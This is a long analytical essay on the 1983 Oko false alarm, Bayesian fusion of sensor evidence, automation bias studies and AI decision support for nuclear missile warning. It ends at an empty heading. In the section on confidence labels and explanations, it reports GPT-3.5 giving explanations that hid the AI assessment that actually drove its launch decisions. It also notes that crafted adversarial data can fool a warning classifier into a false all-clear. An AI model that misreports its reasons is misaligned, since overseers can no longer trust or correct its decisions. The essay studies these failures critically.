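Oko probably reported so few missiles in September 1983 because only a few patches of cloud reflected sunlight toward the satellite. Forden warns that if the reflections had produced hundreds of reports, the Soviet Union might have believed them and launched its missiles. With more patches of cloud over Montana, the same satellite and program might have reported 200 launches, and Petrov would have lost one of his best reasons for doubt.

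## Combining the satellite alert with other sensors

Even a report of 200 launches would have come from a single satellite, and a different kind of sensor might have contradicted it. Both superpowers built their warning systems around dual phenomenology, the principle that two types of sensor using different physics, usually infrared satellites and radars, must agree before anyone believes an attack is under way. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, says that the Russian system relies on this principle just as the American one does. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket's exhaust, while a radar detects radio waves it has bounced off the missile. Sunlit cloud can look like exhaust to a satellite, but it does not return a missile's radar echo. The falling rocket body that misled an American radar in October 1979 produced an echo but had no burning engine for a satellite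 to detect.

Requiring radar to confirm a satellite alert greatly reduces false alarms if the two systems fail independently. Suppose each raises one false alert a year at a random moment, and a radar alert counts as confirmation only if it comes in the quarter of an hour when the missiles should be coming into view. A year has about 35,000 quarter-hours, so a false radar alert would confirm a false satellite alert about once in 35,000 years. But requiring both alerts means missing more attacks. If each system detects 95 attacks in 100, both will detect only about 90. Confirmation also fails when a single fault affects both systems. In November 1979, for example, NORAD's own computers, which combined the data from every sensor, sent a simulated attack to the live display.

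### The sensors on duty in September 1983

In 1972 Soviet industry presented a plan for an integrated warning system, which Podvig describes in his 2002 history. Satellites and over-the-horizon radars would detect launches almost at once, and ordinary radars around the country's borders would detect the approaching warheads. An over-the-horizon radar bounces its signal off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, so it can reach beyond the curve of the Earth. It was the only sensor in the plan that could have checked Oko's reports within minutes using different physics, but these radars never played a significant part in the system. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) attributes this to technical difficulties.

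The ordinary radars worked, and by 1979 the Soviet Union had them at six sites, supplemented by two radars of Moscow's missile defence system. Larger radars at Pechora and Gabala entered service in 1984 and 1985, five years late. Podvig's 2003 article says that the network left the approaches from the north and north-west uncovered. The bearings in his 2002 tables, however, indicate that a missile flying from Montana to Moscow would have crossed the sector of the radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula. Missiles bound for Siberia might have passed outside the coverage of every radar.

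Oko's satellites also had a second channel, the wide-angle picture from their smaller telescopes, which Podvig thinks covered both infrared and visible light. The "satellite radar operators" who told Petrov they had registered no missiles were probably watching this picture. According to the BBC article, they were observing America's missile forces. No ordinary ground radar could do that, and no source describes a radar aboard Oko's satellites. If they were watching this picture, their report came from a channel that could have shown a missile in the first few minutes.

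The report may have been weak evidence. Chatham House says that poor weather prevented a visual check, but cloud over Montana could have hidden a rocket for only about a minute before it climbed into view. Glare from the same sunlight that caused the false launch reports is more likely to have interfered with this check, which was the best way to test them. It was early afternoon at the missile fields, so the wide-angle picture would have shown a bright strip of sunlit cloud along the Earth's edge, close to where a plume would appear.

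A second satellite would have been a better check, because the sun would have been at a different angle to its line of sight. With seven working satellites each watching for six hours a day, an average of 1.75 would have been watching at any moment, although Forden and colleagues describe only one. If a second satellite was watching and gave the same alert, as Chatham House's account implies, the sunlight explanation is less plausible.

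### When a silent radar is evidence

A radar cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above the radar's horizon. Podvig compared flight times with radar coverage and found that Soviet or Russian commanders might not have confirmation from both satellites and radars until 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even ten. By a rough calculation, a missile flying from Montana to Moscow on the path that needs the least energy would climb to about 1,270 km and appear over the Olenegorsk radar's horizon about 17 minutes before impact. The table combines these figures with the two or three minutes Oko's program had to report a launch and the two to five minutes Petrov took to decide.

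| Minutes after the supposed launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A missile would leave its silo |
| About 1 | A satellite could detect its plume |
| 2 to 3 | Oko's first report was due |
| 4 to 8 | Petrov reported a false alarm |
| 13 to 15 | Radars could detect a missile bound for Moscow |
| About 30 | The missile would reach Moscow |

When Petrov telephoned, the ground radars would have shown nothing whether or not the United States had launched missiles from Montana, so the lack of radar data gave him no reason to doubt the alert. Yet Chatham House lists it among the considerations behind his decision, and he sometimes cited it himself. When he spoke of radar, he may have meant the operators of the visual channel. He may also have mixed up what he knew five minutes in with what he learned later, which would be natural in interviews given years afterwards.

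The absence of radar detections did provide slight evidence against one kind of attack, in which the United States fired submarine missiles at the same moment as those in Montana. A missile from a submarine near the Soviet coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less, so radars would detect it much sooner after launch than one from Montana. They might have detected some of the submarine missiles before Petrov picked up the telephone.

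A program that combines sensors has to distinguish between a sensor that could have detected the attack and one that could not yet do so. Let d be the chance that a sensor would have detected an attack by now, and f the chance that it would report something on a quiet night. The likelihood ratio of its silence is then

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

If a sensor has probability d of detecting a real launch and probability f of a false alarm, no detection multiplies the odds of an attack by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is close to 1 − d because f is very small. Five minutes after the launch, d is zero for the radars, so the odds don't change. Once d reaches 0.9, no detection cuts the odds tenfold. Engineers in 1983 could have calculated d for each radar and each minute of flight and stored the results in a short table. d is also zero for a sensor that is broken or pointing the wrong way. Oko's lack of submarine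 alerts was not evidence against a submarine launch, because its designers had left the oceans out of its coverage.

The American alert of 3 June 1980 was the opposite case. The displays showed large numbers of missiles, and satellites should have detected such launches almost immediately, so d was close to one. According to the timeline in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, NORAD reported three minutes after the first false reading that no sensor had detected anything. That silence was very strong evidence that the launches were not real. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless convened a threat assessment conference 21 minutes later.

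Modern software could not have produced radar evidence sooner in 1983, because the curve of the Earth causes the delay. The location of the radars matters more. In most of Podvig's scenarios, the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radar 20 to 25 minutes before impact, since its radars can detect Russian missiles early in their flight and Russia keeps no submarines close to the American coast. Some experts have proposed putting acoustic or video sensors beside missile silos, which could shorten the wait. Podvig objects that in a crisis, the lack of a signal from such a sensor might look like a sign of tampering. In the formula, an enemy who can disable a sensor lowers its d, and commanders who suspect this will find little reassurance in the lack of a signal.

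### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an attack by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. Programs that combine sensors usually work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + log LR₃ + …

Each LR is the likelihood ratio of one piece of evidence. In base-ten logarithms, odds of 1 to 10,000 become −4, even odds become 0, and an increase of 1 means the odds are ten times higher. Evidence for an attack adds to the total, evidence against it subtracts, and the lack of a signal from a sensor that could not have detected anything contributes zero. Any computer of 1983 could have updated this total as evidence arrived.

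The sum is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent both among real attacks and among false alarms, meaning that within each group, one piece doesn't make another more or less likely. Otherwise, the program has to calculate each new ratio given the earlier evidence.

Oko's five reports fail this test badly, because they all came from sunlight on clouds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine real attacks in ten would produce a launch report of the highest grade, and that such a report appears by mistake in one shift out of 500. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.002, or 450. From starting odds of 1 to 10,000, one report raises the chance of an attack to about 4 per cent. A program that treated each later report as independent would multiply the odds by 450 each time, raising the chance to 95 per cent after the second report and 99.99 per cent after the third. After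 the fifth, the odds would be nearly two billion to one in favour of an attack.

The calculation wrongly uses one in 500 for every report. That figure is the chance of a false report on an ordinary shift, but once sunlit cloud has caused one, more are likely within minutes. If another report would follow in 90 per cent of attacks and in 60 per cent of such false alarms, each later report would multiply the odds of an attack by only 1.5. The four later reports together would multiply the odds by about 5, compared with 41 billion if the reports were independent.

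A report from a second satellite watching from another angle would have been stronger evidence than all four of the first satellite's further alerts. It would still not have been fully independent of the first satellite's reports, because the same program would have interpreted the data from both, and an error in the program that did not depend on the angle of the light could have affected both.

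Double counting can also happen after the sensor data has been passed on or analysed. In 1980, duty officers at the Strategic Air Command had two sets of displays, one showing data directly from some of the sensors and the other showing NORAD's analysis of all of them. A program that treated the two as independent evidence would have counted the same satellite data twice. A Soviet program would have faced a similar problem with Petrov's telephone call. His centre only controlled the satellites, so the program would have run one level higher, at the warning system's command post, which received both satellite and radar reports. His verdict rested largely on data that the command post may already have received, but it also drew on his knowledge of Oko's flaws, which was not in the sensor data.

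### The night in numbers

A full calculation needs a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The figures here are illustrative and concern an attack from the missile fields that Oko watched.

The first launch report has the ratio of 450 given above. The total of five missiles has a ratio of 0.01, assuming that one American attack in 100 would be small. This ratio replaces the separate ratios for the four later reports, so that those reports are not counted twice. If the operators of the visual channel would miss a real attack half the time in such glare, and would report no missile in nine false alarms out of ten, the channel's ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.9, or 0.56. In good light they might miss only one attack in ten, which would make the ratio 0.11.

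The sun-angle warning uses the 50-degree limit, which covers 5.3 hours a day in late September. An attack at a random hour would have a 22 per cent chance of falling in that period. If nine in ten false alerts also fell in it, the ratio would be 0.22 divided by 0.9, or about 0.25. This is the most doubtful entry, because choosing such a wide limit depends on hindsight.

If the radars have detected nothing after 15 minutes, the program has to use the missile count to weigh that evidence. Some radar would almost certainly have detected hundreds of missiles. But the low count has already made a massive attack very unlikely, so most of the remaining risk comes from small attacks, which Podvig says the Soviet system could not deal with. If the radars would miss a small attack one time in five, the ratio is 0.2.

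The last three columns give the chance of an attack for three different starting odds.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Change in log-odds | Start: 1 to 10,000 | Start: 1 to 1,000 | Start: 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the siren | | | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Launch report | 450 | +2.65 | 4% | 31% | 98% |
| Only five missiles | 0.01 | −2.00 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 31% |
| No missile in the visual channel | 0.56 | −0.26 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 20% |
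| Sun-angle warning | 0.25 | −0.61 | 0.006% | 0.06% | 6% |
| Radar silence at 15 minutes | 0.2 | −0.70 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

For the first column, the whole night comes to

−4 + 2.65 − 2.00 − 0.26 − 0.61 − 0.70 = −4.92

or odds of about 1 to 80,000. Most of the work is done within a few minutes by the missile count. With either of the two lower starting odds, the program could have marked the alert as very doubtful before Petrov's call, without the sun-angle rule and without the radars. With the highest, it would still have given one chance in five of a real attack at that point.

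The program that multiplied five reports as if they were independent would still have put the odds at about 50 million to one in favour of an attack after accounting for the visual channel, the sun's angle and the silent radars. Dual phenomenology would have prevented this error only as a strict rule that no alarm counts without radar confirmation, because in a sum of log-odds, a large enough error from one sensor can outweigh an accurate report from another.

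The result also depends heavily on the ratio for the launch report. Chatham House quotes Petrov as telling an interviewer, "We built the system to rule out the possibility of false alarms". A designer who believed this might have allowed for one false alert in a million shifts instead of one in 500. The ratio for the first report would then be 900,000, and even with starting odds of 1 to 10,000, the program would put the chance of an attack at 99 per cent. The count and the visual channel would lower it to 33 per cent, which is not far from Petrov's own even odds. He may have reasoned roughly this way, but the numbers are invented, so the resemblance could easily be a coincidence.

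By 15 minutes, the lack of radar detections would have reduced that 33 per cent to about 9 per cent, or to 2 per cent with the sun-angle warning. Petrov felt sure the alert was false only after 23 minutes. If those minutes are counted from his telephone call, that was 27 to 31 minutes after the supposed launch, about when the first warheads would have landed. The command post above him could have had radar evidence more than ten minutes earlier, but apparently nobody passed it on to him.

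### Operation RYaN and the starting odds

No sensor measures how likely an attack was before the alert. Soviet doctrine gave a reason to set that probability low. Podvig explains that the military firmly believed a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days would precede any use of nuclear weapons, so an attack without one would have been unexpected. But September 1983 was tense, three weeks after the Korean airliner was shot down. In his 2006 article, Podvig grants that a warning is less believable when relations are good, but adds that a short-term setback can change the context quickly, and that a serious enough false alarm can do so by itself.

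Since 1981, the KGB had been searching for signs of an American first strike in Operation RYaN, named after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made this search the service's main objective in a speech that the National Security Archive published in 2018.

The operation also had a computer model. Blank's *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* reports that the model used 40,000 military, political and economic factors, including 292 indicators that agents reported from abroad, and that more than 200 people worked to enter the data. The model calculated Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet leaders considered the balance stable at 70 per cent or more, and by 1983 the figure had fallen to 45. Blank's account is secondhand, so the figures need some caution.

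The model therefore compared strength. To turn 45 per cent into a probability of attack, someone would have had to assume how likely the United States was to strike when it was ahead. Blank says nobody knows why the Soviet leaders expected such a strike. A program that started from this figure would have made an assumption about American intentions look like a measurement.

The agents' reports would have caused a different problem, because agents had reason to report warning signs even when they doubted an attack was coming. They watched for activity in and around government offices, the amount of blood in blood banks and the movement of officials into secure housing. Many KGB officers abroad thought Moscow was being paranoid, but, Blank writes, they reported what they thought their leaders wanted to hear. A report of warning signs was therefore about as likely without an attack as with one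 (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it would have added little evidence to the satellite alert.

Suppose a program instead gave each suspicious indicator a modest ratio of 1.1 and treated them as independent. Fifty of them would multiply the odds by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, raising starting odds of 1 to 1,000 to roughly 1 to 9. That is close to the last column of the table, in which a single launch report produces a 98 per cent chance of attack. On the logarithmic scale, the fifty reports add 2.07, which would have cancelled out the 2.00 subtracted for the low missile count, Petrov's best-known reason for doubt, before the siren sounded. As with the clouds, the error is to treat reports with a common cause as independent, and here that cause was Moscow's demand for reports.

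There is no evidence that anyone connected RYaN's computer to Oko, but people can carry the same bias into a decision without such a link. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* argues that if planners assume an attack could come at any minute, that assumption will dominate their checklists and their judgement. A program would at least have shown the starting odds of an attack as a number that someone could question.

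Accurate reports from RYaN could have improved a combined system. If the United States had been about to attack, some officials would probably have moved to shelters and some command aircraft would have taken off. Suppose reliable observers would notice such preparations before nine attacks in ten, and would wrongly report them on one quiet night in ten. A report that nothing unusual was happening would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 0.11, and would divide the odds of an attack by nine. Unlike radar data, such a report could have been available before the first siren. But agents would have had to report normal activity as readily as warning signs such as a full car park at the White House.

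## What a confident machine verdict does to human doubt

An officer who receives a machine's estimate still has to decide how far to believe it. Petrov doubted Oko partly because he knew its faults firsthand. If a more reliable system had made the same mistake, the officer on duty might never have seen it fail before and might have confirmed the attack.

### Petrov's knowledge of Oko

Petrov's regular job was working on the programs that produced the alert. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says he knew the system was new and relatively untested, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists his doubts about the satellite technology among his reasons. An officer who only operated Oko would have seen the same reliability grade on the screen but known less about the software behind it.

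*The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (November 2017), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that if another officer in Petrov's place had "simply trusted the early warning system", the result could have been nuclear war. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) makes the more general point that users of an automated warning system might surrender their judgement to it in a crisis. This argument can be extended into an objection to better machines, because a system with a long record of success would lead more officers to trust it in this way.

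Some of that trust would be justified. Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and a machine that hardly ever raises a false alarm deserves to be believed. Take an officer who puts the odds of an attack during a 12-hour shift at 1 to 10,000, and suppose that nine real attacks in ten would produce a report of the highest grade. Such a report should bring him to even odds only if the chance of a false one is no more than

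0.9 / 10,000 = 0.00009 per shift

That is one false report in about 11,000 shifts, or one every 15 years. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was this low would take about 46 years of operation without a false report. If the officer starts from odds of 1 to 1,000, less than five years would be enough.

An officer who believed the siren in calm times because the system had worked well for ten years would therefore be trusting it more than its record justified. The same belief might have been reasonable in a month as tense as September 1983, even though the alert was false.

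### The lumberjack effect

Psychologists call a related pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe their own meta-analysis of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation (the "DOA" of the title). The more of a task the machine took over, the better people and machine performed together while it worked, and the worse people performed when it failed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a failure. According to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, the usual explanation is that operators lose track of what is happening.

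The meta-analysis found that the harm was most likely when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Oko only analysed information, as would a better classifier in its place. A program that recommended retaliation or suppressed alerts by itself would be more dangerous because it would be choosing an action.

The lumberjack effect concerns how much a machine does, but there is similar evidence about how often it is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If this finding applies to Oko, its poor record helped keep its operators alert.

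It is unclear whether the lumberjack effect holds for trained staff doing their real jobs. In 2019 Jamieson and Skraaning reported that more automation did not make professional operators worse at handling failures in a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant. Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because the fault was in a valve and the computer aid kept working. They also note that the study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. They accept that few studies had tested real operators in complex settings, and they leave the question open. Petrov and his colleagues were trained operators doing their real jobs, so laboratory results are an uncertain guide to how they would have behaved.

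### Experiments with wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. After five practice rounds, they classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

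People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Harder rounds made people about 3.5 percentage points more likely to follow the AI, but those rounds had both less time and more hidden features, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear. The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

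Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, and counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent, but those percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, their statistical model gives 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

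The study is encouraging about military training, but it does not show what made the cadets more careful. Their knowledge of AI, an obvious possible explanation, had no significant effect in the model. Petrov also knew the weaknesses of one particular program. Neither experiment tested that kind of knowledge, since no participant had worked on the software advising them.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in four rounds out of nine, so about 1,560 rounds should have included such advice. The researchers counted 1,592, which is so close that their count seems to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

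People have died both because operators relied too much on automation and because they rejected a correct machine finding. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of the American Patriot missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn say that organisational practice, which favoured the automatic settings, made these accidents more likely. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the finding and shot the airliner down.

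Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, isolated the effect of time pressure more cleanly, though in medicine. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right alone followed a wrong estimate from the AI.

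Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, so their errors were larger when it was wrong. Experts with more experience, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on it less. Petrov had little time and long experience with his system, so the study gives no clear prediction for him. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely on machines more or less.

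The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they thought well of AI. The report also says that automation bias seems to vary with how accountable people are. Petrov felt accountable. He told the BBC he knew that nobody could correct any mistake he made.

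### A simulated Petrov

An experiment for an undergraduate thesis, summarised in *AI-nuclear integration*, came much closer to Petrov's situation. Its 113 participants each worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but that assessment put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

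| What participants had seen | Share who launched | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| An AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| An AI that had failed badly in one of them | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The whole effect comes from about eight extra launches, a figure calculated from the published percentages and the total of 113 people. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and none received the same advice from a human, so some may have deferred to any adviser, human or machine. In the aircraft experiment, human analysts changed the cadets' answers almost as often as the AI did.

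Even so, the last row is the best experimental support for the idea that Petrov's familiarity with Oko's flaws protected him. Participants who had seen one serious failure launched about as rarely as those who had no AI. The other group became more trusting after only four good results, and a warning officer might see a system perform well for years.

### Confidence labels and explanations

A machine that states its confidence might help people trust it only when that confidence is high. The aircraft experiments tested something similar by describing advisers as well tested or not. The civilians in the comparison with West Point cadets took almost no notice of the label. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not.

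Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good judgement, because the cadets responded to evidence of quality. But the label in the experiment was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so a favourable label made the cadets more willing to accept wrong advice. Their habit was sensible, but it would have worked against Petrov if Oko had come with an excellent test record and still mistaken sunlight for missiles. A label helps only if it is accurate for the case at hand, and Oko's reliability grade was wrong for the 1983 alert.

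Explanations have a mixed record. Lecture slides from NASA propose making automation more transparent so that people keep track of the situation and respond better to a failure, ideally without losing any of automation's benefits. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

An explanation can also misstate the reason for a verdict. The thesis tested two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the same five crises. In the last crisis, GPT-3.5 launched in none of ten runs without the AI assessment and in nine of ten with it. In five of those nine runs, its explanation left out the assessment and described the warning indicators as looking dangerous. An officer who read that explanation would have looked for the error in the indicators instead of the assessment.

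### The displays of June 1980

American officers met a similar problem in June 1980, when a faulty chip made their displays show missiles that did not exist. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig stresses that the officers gave a lot of weight to these random numbers even though their satellite and radar data showed no attack. He suggests imagining that the screen had instead shown a sophisticated AI's assessment. Officers could telephone the warning centre to check, but the call might not settle the question if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its conclusion.

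The officers' behaviour is only partly evidence of misplaced belief in the warning, because the command posts soon rejected it and procedures kept the alert going anyway. When the error returned on 6 June, the staff already knew that the system was producing false messages, but bomber crews started their engines again. The Strategic Air Command took 13 minutes to stand down after the conference on the alert ended. Podvig thinks it might have helped if the checklist had included an option such as "I don't trust this thing and have no idea why it behaves like this".

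His concern about AI displays does not depend on what the officers believed. The chip's erratic numbers made the error easier to recognise, but Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are often plausible. A wrong assessment could be consistent across every screen and from minute to minute. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns more generally that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they see, even if they still decide whether to launch.

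### When the machine doubts a real attack

A machine can also mislead people by giving false reassurance. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, considers an AI adviser that could offer compelling evidence that an alert was false, and so recommend restraint. Petrov would have welcomed such an adviser in 1983, but in a real attack it could persuade an officer to ignore the warning.

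How much the machine's verdict should change the officer's estimate of an attack depends on its error rates. Suppose it labels 95 in 100 false alarms "probably false", but also 5 in 100 real attacks. The likelihood ratio of the label is 0.05 divided by 0.95, or 1 to 19. An officer who began at even odds, as Petrov did, should still put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent. That is low enough to wait for the radars, but far too high to stop watching. An officer who took "probably false" to mean "false" would see no reason to keep watching.

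There is less direct evidence about this error than about false alarms. The aircraft experiments did not test whether people fail to act when a machine raises no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in aviation and monitoring, people overlook problems that older kinds of automated systems fail to flag. Kahn and colleagues write that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An officer may therefore find an all-clear easier to accept than an alarm.

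An enemy might also produce the all-clear on purpose. Horowitz and colleagues point out that specially designed data can cause a neural network to misclassify its input with high confidence, and that nobody had a complete defence in 2019. An attacker who knew which features led the program to flag an alert as false could try to imitate them.

The harm from a false all-clear depends on how leaders would have responded to the warning. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, a false all-clear would mainly have delayed their preparations. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has included reliable data on a missile launch among the grounds for using nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks the aim may have been to keep an attacker guessing. If Russia would launch on such data, both a false all-clear and a false alarm would have worse consequences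 now than in 1983.

### Petrov as evidence against the objection

Oko reported the attack with high confidence and Petrov still doubted it, so a confident verdict does not always silence a person who has reasons to question it. A program that flagged the alert as doubtful would have supported him, and it would have given a less knowledgeable officer the same doubts. Petrov was only a substitute that night, so the Soviet Union could not count on having an expert in the algorithms on duty. Horowitz and colleagues, who worry about automation bias, also think that well-designed automation could reduce accidents and give leaders more time.

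This reply works only if the better machine recognises the false alert. If it doesn't, the officer's trust makes its error more dangerous. The two possibilities can be weighed by counting how often officers would accept a false alert, using the rates at which participants launched in the simulated crisis as a rough stand-in for acceptance:

accepted false alerts per year = false alerts per year × share that officers accept

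Suppose an old system produces one false alert a year and officers accept 9 per cent of them. They are misled about once in 11 years. A better system produces one false alert in ten years, but the officers trust it more and accept 31 per cent. They are then misled about once in 32 years, so the better system is still safer. If years of good service led officers to accept nearly every alert, they would be misled about once in ten years, roughly as often as with the old system.

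The machine therefore has to improve faster than trust in it grows. That may be harder than the calculation suggests, because the false alerts a better system lets through will be the ones that most resemble an attack, and officers will have had less practice in recognising them.

We cannot tell from Petrov's decision how often other officers would have doubted Oko. Even if only one Soviet duty officer in 20 would have rejected the alert, one of those officers could have been on duty that night. There may also be cases nobody has heard of, because an officer who accepted a false alert and was corrected by a higher command post would have had little reason to give interviews about it.

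We also cannot tell from that night which of Petrov's reasons was decisive, because they all suggested a false alarm and together only brought him to even odds. An officer with the same evidence but more trust in the computer might have thought an attack a little more likely and confirmed it, or he might have made the same telephone call as Petrov.

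## Using these checks in AI decision support for missile warning

The United States and Russia could both use the checks drawn from the 1983 alert, but they would add them to very different systems. At the end of 2026, the United States is replacing its warning satellites and seeking AI that can combine their data with other intelligence. Russia may not have enough working satellites to check one against another.

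### American warning in late 2026

American missile warning is already partly automatic. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that machines detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. The hardware is also changing. In June 2025, *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (Albon, 2025) reported that the first launch of a next-generation warning satellite had been delayed to 2026. On 1 October 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported that the Space Force had retired its last two DSP satellites as it prepared to field a new warning network.

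Some of the new software learns from data. Agahi describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. In 1983, a test for whether an object was climbing would also have measured speed and altitude.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, described what the Pentagon wants next in more detail in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals that closed on 24 September 2026. The software should merge satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. New data should reach the display within five seconds, ideally within two. The software must handle bursts of about 5 gigabytes a minute,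 roughly 200 times the normal flow. Every output must include transparent reasoning, a confidence score and a record of where the data came from.

Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the Pentagon's aim as cutting through the confusion of missile defence, a broader task than deciding whether a nuclear attack has begun. In its call, the Pentagon also seeks alerts that can feed automated workflows, in which other software might act on an alert before anyone has looked at it.

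### Russia's satellites and radars

The best public estimate of how many Russian warning satellites work rose from perhaps one to possibly four within four days. Podvig made the lower estimate on 28 December 2025 in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2025). He looked for the small orbit corrections that working satellites make, and two of the three satellites that had seemed healthy in March appeared to have stopped making them.

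Colleagues questioned this, and on 1 January Podvig conceded in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026) that he might have spoken too soon. Oko's satellites had to hold their orbits precisely to see missiles against black space, so regular orbit corrections were a very good sign that they were working. The Tundra satellites that replaced them can apparently detect missiles against the Earth, so they can drift more. Two other satellite watchers, Jonathan McDowell and Scott Tilley, had noticed that four Tundra satellites were still close to their usual stations. Tilley added that all four had begun shifting west at about the same time, which looks more like a planned move than four breakdowns, and that he had picked up normal radio activity. Podvig found this fairly convincing but still doubted that the constellation was healthy.

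Podvig's description of Tundra contradicts Postol, who inferred from the orbits that the satellites watch only the Earth's edge. His account would at least explain the looser orbits. If he is right, the satellites view their targets against sunlit cloud for much of the day, and Russia relies more on software to reject reflections than Oko's designers intended.

According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning*, specialists believe that four satellites can cover every likely launch area continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten. Each Oko satellite watched the American missile fields for six hours a day, so four of them would cover the whole day only if no two watched at the same time, and no launch would be seen by more than one. Tundra satellites can probably watch for longer, which would give some overlap. If only one is working, much of the day is uncovered.

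The status of some radars is also uncertain, as Podvig reports in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026). Ukrainian drones apparently damaged both radars at Armavir in May 2024, and he does not know whether they have resumed work. The radar site at Olenegorsk matters more here, because a missile flying from Montana to Moscow would cross its sector. It is unclear whether the old radar there still operates. The latest available image of its replacement, from 2021, shows a largely completed building. Other northern radars, at Pechora and Vorkuta, might also detect such a missile.

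Podvig writes that losing satellites is not necessarily a cause for alarm, because Russia relies on them less than the United States does. That lower reliance also makes a false satellite alert less likely to lead to war. But without satellites, a false radar alert is harder to dismiss. When radars detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, Russian leaders probably concluded that no large attack was under way because the satellites showed no launches. The absence of launches was useful evidence only because satellites were watching the American missile fields.

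### Whether AI would give leaders more time

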